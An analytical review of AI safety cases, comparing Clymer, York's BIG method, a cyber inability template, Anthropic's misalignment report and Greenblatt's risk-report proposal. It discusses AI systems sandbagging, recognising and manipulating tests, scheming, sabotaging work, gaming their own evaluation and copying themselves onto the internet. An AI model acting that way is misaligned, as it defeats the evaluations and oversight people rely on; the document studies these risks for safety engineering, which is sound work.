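Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more powerful. To argue inability, developers have a red team work out how the system or its users might cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted them. The red team then designs test tasks that the system would have to be able to do before it could carry out such a plan. The developers train the system on those tasks, and if it still fails, they argue that it couldn't carry out the plan. Clymer and colleagues recognise that the red team is unlikely to think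 of every plan, so the developers must also argue that the red team is good enough compared with the people who might misuse the system.

McDermid and colleagues doubt that an inability argument can be strong without a full understanding of the model, which they consider unrealistic for a model with millions or billions of internal values. They criticize deference more harshly, because an adviser trained on the same data as the model it assesses may have the same blind spots and might learn to game its own evaluation. This is a serious objection, and developers would have to show that the two models fail in different ways.

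Their other objection, that deference seems "akin to solving the halting problem", is weaker. The halting problem is unsolvable because no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. An AI adviser only has to give a sufficiently reliable judgement about one model, not every possible model, and human experts have to do no more than that in a safety case.

Habli and colleagues redraw the four arguments as a GSN pattern. The top claim is that the model's capabilities don't cause unacceptable outcomes. For each capability, the developer argues either that it can't cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The developer also has to define "unacceptable outcomes" and say what makes an AI adviser credible. Clymer and colleagues had already used GSN and asked developers to specify the unacceptable outcomes, so the pattern is less new than it looks.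 The main advance is that it now supports an argument about a whole system.

The redrawing also changes what deference means. Clymer and colleagues treat the adviser's opinion as evidence that another system is safe, much like a human expert's opinion. Habli and colleagues treat oversight by an AI adviser as an external control that reduces risk. An opinion reduces risk only if someone acts on it, so a developer using the York pattern would have to show what happens when the adviser's opinion is negative.

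### Can a model be dangerous by itself?

Habli and colleagues write that a general-purpose model "does not, on its own, have the capability of producing harm". In their example, a model that could help a non-expert develop a known biological threat leads to harm only if that person wants to cause it and has the resources to use what the model provides. A complete safety argument therefore has to cover the society around the model as well as the model itself.

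This is true, but explosives in a warehouse also need something to set them off, and engineers still treat them as a hazard. When a company releases a model to the public, it can safely assume that some users will be malicious. That is enough context to start the analysis, even if nobody knows who those users are.

A model may also have a deployment context before its release. Clymer and colleagues include internal deployment in their framework, such as a developer using a powerful model to automate its own research. The model is then part of a system, with access to computers and people who rely on its work. The framework begins with a description of that whole system, including its humans and ordinary software, and of the setting where it will run. Habli and colleagues describe work of this type as judging capabilities "in isolation of a specific deployment environment". That description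 fits the inability argument, which is meant to hold in any realistic setting, but not the framework as a whole. York's researchers criticise this literature further in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

Habli and colleagues take a more moderate position in their conclusions, under the heading "Context is Key, but Capability Assurance is Essential". They write that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight, are worrying whatever the use. They argue that developers should make sure, with high confidence, that models don't have these capabilities, rather than label the capabilities safe or unsafe, and should assess the risk as soon as they know the context.

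These two examples matter because if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results are unreliable for every system that uses it, whether in a hospital or on a ship. In York's terms, this is a common cause of failure in the evidence.

The position is harder to apply to knowledge of biology or computer security, which has many good uses that a developer will want to keep. It also doesn't specify how much confidence is enough. ALARP doesn't help, because engineers must estimate a risk before they can weigh the cost of reducing it further against the benefit. If the risk can't be known without the context, an upstream developer needs another rule for when to stop, and BIG doesn't supply one.

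### Few cases to learn from

Habli and colleagues concede that designing for safety is hardest with frontier models. They also say the frontier arguments they borrow are at an early stage and that nobody has yet scrutinised them independently. Their example for the general-purpose layer is a test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the British and American AI safety institutes, which found that users could get round its safeguards and obtain help with potentially harmful requests. A safety case could cite that test as evidence, but the test doesn't show how to build the argument.

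The BIG paper ends by calling for case studies, citing an "urgent need" for them. Its examples come from separate projects, so no single system goes through all the layers. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy (2025) nonetheless announced BIG as a "practical solution". In the same announcement, Habli more cautiously called it an "actionable position paper" and a first step.

The University of York's *The BIG Argument*, the web page for the method, offers the paper and a brochure but lists no worked safety case. Later papers have taken up parts of the problem:

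- Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What’s Your Context*, build on BIG for engineers who want to put closed-source models into safety-critical systems, and restate the open problems they face.
- Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, consider language models that take over text-processing jobs from people, with the triage of patients after surgery as an example of a job where mistakes are dangerous.
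- *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) appraises the safety of language models in cars, and draws on both PRAISE and the upstream and downstream paper.

York's researchers remain wary of the most ambitious uses. Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, advises organisations to build a wider system around a generative AI tool to catch its errors, and warns that this may take as much work as developing custom software. Alexander thinks that letting such a tool choose medical treatment or turn a passenger's spoken instructions into a car's movements "could be extremely dangerous", and wants laboratory research, cross-industry standards and new methods of safety analysis for this technology before anyone does so.

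## The 2026 critique of frontier AI safety cases and the answers to it

In 2025 Habli and colleagues borrowed the frontier researchers' arguments for the model layer of BIG. Habli took a harder line with Shaun Feakins and Phillip Morgan in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. They argued that research on frontier AI safety cases had taken the term "safety case" from safety engineering but left out much of the method. All three list their affiliation as SAINTS, the doctoral training centre that Habli runs, rather than the Centre for Assuring Autonomy.

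The critics use the term "alignment safety cases" for the work they criticise, which includes papers by independent researchers, the UK AI Security Institute and AI companies. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. The critics think that the tests in this work could form an important part of a safety evaluation, but that justifying a model after developing it is only part of a safety case's purpose.

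### A borrowed record

Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out that the founding papers justify safety cases by their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That justification holds only if those industries' methods carry over to AI. AI developers who keep the name "safety case" but drop the methods can't cite those industries' record, and should describe what they produce as evidence presented at deployment.

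The reasoning is valid, but it applies only if no relevant technique carries over, and the criticized papers do borrow some. Clymer and colleagues draw their arguments in GSN and model their framework on failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out what happens when each part of a system fails. The record gives less support the more methods are missing, but it still gives some.

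Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue for safety cases not only from their record but also because they give regulators a flexible way to assess models whose capabilities and safeguards change quickly. The record mostly shows adoption, since hardly anyone has measured whether safety cases prevent accidents. An AI company that copied every method faithfully would still lack evidence that they do.

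### A template for cyberattacks

The most specific charge concerns an inability argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They used Claims, Arguments, Evidence, a simpler notation than GSN. A developer who follows the template does this:

1. Divide the risk into conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, and novel attacks.
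2. For conventional attacks, describe the easiest ways in which the model could help someone do harm. In the example, it helps a technical person without security expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could.
3. Choose safe tasks to stand in for the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find a string of text hidden in a practice system.
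4. Set the pass mark by finding out how people at each skill level perform without the model.
5. Test the model and show that it can't lift the weaker attacker to the higher mark.
6. Show that the testers got the model's best performance out of it, and that it wasn't "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming.

The template relies on the assumption that a model which can't help with the easiest attacks probably can't help with harder ones. This assumption is reasonable for people, but a model's abilities can be uneven, so a developer would need evidence that attacks which are harder for people are also harder for the model.

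Feakins, Habli and Morgan object to the other branch because the claim that the model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" has evidence directly beneath it, with no argument in between. They are right about the diagram, but Goemans and colleagues explain in prose why they include each piece of evidence: monitoring for new kinds of attack, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They also list two defeaters, or reasons the claim might fail: harm could come faster than anyone can respond, and a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a model.

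Kelly's procedure lets an engineer link a claim directly to evidence once the claim is small enough. This claim is very large, and the evidence doesn't support it. A plan for noticing and containing new attacks doesn't show that there is no risk of them. The plan is also a safeguard, and an inability argument is supposed to hold without safeguards. York's complaint is about substance as well as notation, because Goemans and colleagues would probably have had to weaken the claim if they had written out the missing argument.

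In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined the same template using Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method for challenging a safety case and judging how far to believe it. They took a fragment whose seven components all had to be true, and treated the components as independent. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, a developer would have to be 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A developer who was 95% confident in each component could be only about 70% confident in the whole.

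A complete safety case has far more than seven components, so it would need even higher confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might help. They had language models act as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities, which makes the procedure easier to repeat and inspect but doesn't make the estimates right, because the models may share the same mistaken assumptions. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the numbers are hard to justify but that trying to produce them improves the safety case.

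This problem is harder for developers than the one the York researchers found. Developers could quickly add the missing argument about novel attacks, but doing so would expose hidden assumptions, and they would need very high confidence in each of those too.

### Hard standards and risk cases

Clymer and colleagues recommend turning guidelines for safety cases into "hard standards" as far as possible. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that a safety case is supposed to change with the system, and that turning it into rules removes the flexibility that justified using one.

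Clymer and colleagues do recommend clear-cut rules, but as an addition to judgement, and they want each rule linked explicitly to the argument behind it. One of their examples is an early Anthropic policy of securing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if the model could survive and copy itself on the internet. The argument behind this rule is that a model is probably safe if it can't survive and copy itself in this way, or if its weights are secure and the company monitors it well.

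Safety standards committees generally don't record the reasons for their rules, and publishing a rule with its reasons avoids this fault. York's own methods also produce fixed limits, such as the accuracy required of a pedestrian detector under AMLAS. Feakins, Habli and Morgan themselves suggest that frontier AI needs industry standards like those for cars. Theirs is a good objection to a rule that stays in force after its argument has failed, but Clymer and colleagues don't propose such a rule.

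The dispute about "risk cases" is partly about terminology. Haddon-Cave wanted risk cases to replace safety cases, but the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan. They fault Clymer and colleagues for recommending risk cases alongside safety cases and for describing risk cases in little detail.

Their history is correct, but Clymer and colleagues use the term differently. In their proposal, a group of outside experts would write the case against the system, and the regulator would hear both sides, "essentially putting AI systems 'on trial'". The Ministry's decision has little bearing on this proposal, which also directly addresses Leveson's worry that people who set out to argue for safety overlook the evidence against it. Barrett and colleagues, working from an assurance method, likewise recommend outside challengers whose explicit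 job is to find flaws.

### Before and after release

York's broadest criticism is that frontier safety cases assess whether a finished model is safe to release, when they should cover the model from design to decommissioning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. For a model, such decisions might include filtering weapons-related material out of the training data, or refusing to build an architecture whose reasoning people can't read.

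The complaint is fair about development. Clymer et al. and Goemans et al. both say they focus on deployment decisions, though both add that safety cases could inform training decisions. The complaint is less fair about what happens after release, because Clymer et al. want auditors to monitor systems continuously and to revoke a certificate when new evidence undermines the safety case.

Developers also have good reason to say little about training in an inability argument. If a model is too weak to do harm, how the developer trained it hardly matters. The training history becomes important once the developer accepts that the model could do harm and argues that it won't.

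*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's first report on whether a model, Claude Opus 4, might sabotage its work in a way that led to catastrophe. Anthropic had planned to argue separately that the model wasn't capable of this, didn't intend it and couldn't get away with it. None of the three arguments was strong enough alone, and the capability argument was already doubtful for simple kinds of sabotage. The team instead described nine routes to catastrophe and combined dozens of smaller claims to argue that each route was unlikely.

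The work took about six months, and Anthropic published the report months after it had released the model, which is what York's researchers complain about. But the exercise also worked as they say a safety case should. The team found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the nine routes. If the team had started during development, it might have found the problem before release.

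Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes further into development. Its section on misalignment has eight main claims, several with sub-claims. One of these is that the company's training processes are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed.

*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that safety cases can help show decision-makers that a system is safe and can support the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul. It also lists open questions about method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan acknowledge that the paper discusses risk assessment and development, but find the discussion too brief. They also object to a separate "pretraining safety case", which they think would split an assessment that ought to be whole.

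That objection is hard to reconcile with York's own work, since AMLAS covers one component and BIG joins several separate arguments. Splitting the work is harmless if somebody checks how the parts fit together. York is more convincing on organisational culture. Feakins, Habli and Morgan read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments from culture matter only for less capable systems. The Nimrod's safety case showed how important it is that staff report problems and that managers listen, and this surely matters more when a model is more capable and less transparent.

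The York researchers have shown that the method for making frontier AI safety cases is incomplete, which its developers had largely admitted. Hilton and colleagues present their questions as unsolved, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues said in 2024 that safety cases for future systems would probably need major research breakthroughs.

### Hazards, owners and a sketch

In York's alternative, engineers describe the system and its surroundings and then identify hazardous events, which are roughly what AI researchers call threat models. They eliminate each hazard if they can and otherwise make the harm less likely or less severe. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept any remaining risk or pay for more work. A tracking system linked to the hazard log can show who has to act on each hazard. The engineers repeat the process throughout the system's life and build the safety argument from its results.

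One benefit is that the log would include failures too small to count as catastrophes. Feakins, Habli and Morgan ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage. If the same fault can cause both minor and catastrophic failures, developers would benefit from recording the minor ones, because those are the ones they can learn from.

Their worked example is less convincing. A model may learn about weapons from its training data, and the developer can't remove all of that material, so it trains the model on people's preferences to refuse dangerous requests. Because this doesn't always work, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner may then accept the increase in sycophancy caused by preference training. But sycophancy is a side effect, and they don't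 say how likely the model still is to help someone build a weapon, which is the risk the owner most needs to decide about.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also contains a GSN sketch whose top goal is that the frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Below that goal are two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and weapons-related capabilities. For each, the developer argues that controls exist during development, at deployment and afterwards, and cites evidence for them. Markers show where the developer must state its confidence in a claim.

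Unlike the cyber template, the sketch covers the whole life of a model, but it is much less detailed. Its evidence comes from published research by many groups, not from tests of one system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan say that the two hazardous events it covers are only two of many possible ones, so even a completed version would leave the top goal unproven. Despite its faults, the cyber template specifies which tests a developer should run and what result would count.

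### When the worst case has no limit

Feakins, Habli and Morgan recognise that ordinary risk assessment is hard to apply to human extinction, because the severity "would appear to be infinite". They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, since a risk owner may deploy a system once the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

ALARP makes the problem worse. If a safety measure lowers the probability of a harm by Δp, and the harm has severity S, the measure is worth Δp × S. If S is infinite, every such measure has infinite value, however small Δp is. No cost can be grossly greater than that, so the developer could never stop adding measures and deploy.

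Assigning the harm a very large but finite severity gives an answer, but one that is hard to use. If the harm is the death of eight billion people, lowering its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, which would justify an enormous expense. But nobody can measure a change that small in a risk of this kind. Goemans and colleagues avoided numerical limits because developers can't yet evaluate them reliably.

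Clymer and colleagues propose a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, for example 0.1%, with lower ceilings for worse outcomes. A ceiling at least defines when a risk is too high, whatever it would cost to reduce. But it has the same measurement problem, and somebody has to choose the figure. The developer can't reasonably choose the figure for extinction by itself, since everyone else would bear nearly all of the risk. Feakins, Habli and Morgan say that regulators and users should help to decide how much risk to tolerate, but they don't explain how.

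### A model that recognises a test

Bird-strike tests are informative because an aircraft behaves the same way in a test as in service, whereas a language model may behave differently. When Goemans and colleagues wrote their template in 2024, they thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. They proposed fine-tuning a model on successful answers as a check, but warned that this might not bring out a hidden ability.

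By July 2026 Anthropic had acknowledged the problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company expects to keep the risk of sabotage within its recommended standard but does not guarantee this, because models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Its August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

Engineers can record this problem in the hazard log, but they still need evidence that their controls work, and that evidence usually comes from behavioural tests. Feakins, Habli and Morgan cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that used deliberative alignment to cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A risk owner can rely on that reduction only if models behave in use as they did in the tests.

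York's demand for evidence from every stage is most persuasive when a model can recognise an evaluation. Training records, examination of the model's internal workings, and monitoring in real use don't all depend on the model behaving naturally in a test. None of them is conclusive, but the model would have to defeat several kinds of evidence.

### Risk reports instead

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, would rather companies published risk reports than safety cases. In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025) describes a report that collects all the significant evidence about catastrophic risk at a company, for and against. It would cover safety incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and the gaps in what the company knows. Outside experts would review it and comment on anything the company had removed before publication.

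Greenblatt expects that researchers who have to write a safety case will start looking for reasons to call the model safe. He also expects companies to go ahead even if they can't make a good case, which gives them a strong incentive to produce a bad one.

Greenblatt himself raises the main objection, which is that the burden of proof should be on the developer, and that "the company can't show that this is safe" is a much better reason to stop than "nobody has found compelling evidence of danger". He agrees about the burden of proof, but doubts that a poor safety case would trigger strong action. He suggests that companies could include a safety case in the risk report, where others can criticise it.

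Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that a proper safety case already gathers evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is really criticising the alignment version of safety cases. They treat his complaint as support for their own. They leave out his position on the burden of proof and his suggestion of putting a safety case inside the report, both of which bring his view closer to theirs than they acknowledge.

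The reply also describes how engineers ought to write a safety case, while Greenblatt predicts what a company under commercial pressure will write. The Nimrod safety case supports his prediction, and it came from an industry with decades of practice. Greenblatt admits that renaming the document doesn't remove the pressure, so a lot depends on whether outsiders can see the evidence.

### What the companies now promise

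In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* named two developers whose plans for highly capable models included safety cases. Google DeepMind's framework had a "safety case with red team validation", and Anthropic's plans had "affirmative cases". Feakins, Habli and Morgan count Google DeepMind's 2025 framework among the industry's uses of safety cases, which is good evidence for that year but doesn't establish what the company promises now. Neither source lists a comparable commitment by OpenAI, though the list by Feakins, Habli and Morgan is only illustrative.

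Anthropic's earlier policy required an affirmative case about misalignment once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later the company rewrote the policy around regular risk reports. In the July 2026 version, the term "safety case" appears only in the record of past changes. Bowman had already explained that Anthropic avoided the term because in other fields it implies rigorous methods and decades of statistics, which AI safety doesn't have.

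The new policy keeps several things that the York researchers ask for. Every three to six months, Anthropic must describe the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are accountable for that risk, because they decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company does next.

Anthropic no longer has an unconditional duty to show that the risk is acceptable. It recommends that every frontier developer "make a strong argument" for safety, but says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. It promises to delay development until it has such an argument, but only if it has a clear lead over its competitors. If its competitors all have strong safety measures, it promises to match them. This is close to Greenblatt's proposal and has the weakness he acknowledged,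 which is that a company can candidly report a high risk and carry on.

Outside review has at least produced a public disagreement. METR, a non-profit evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
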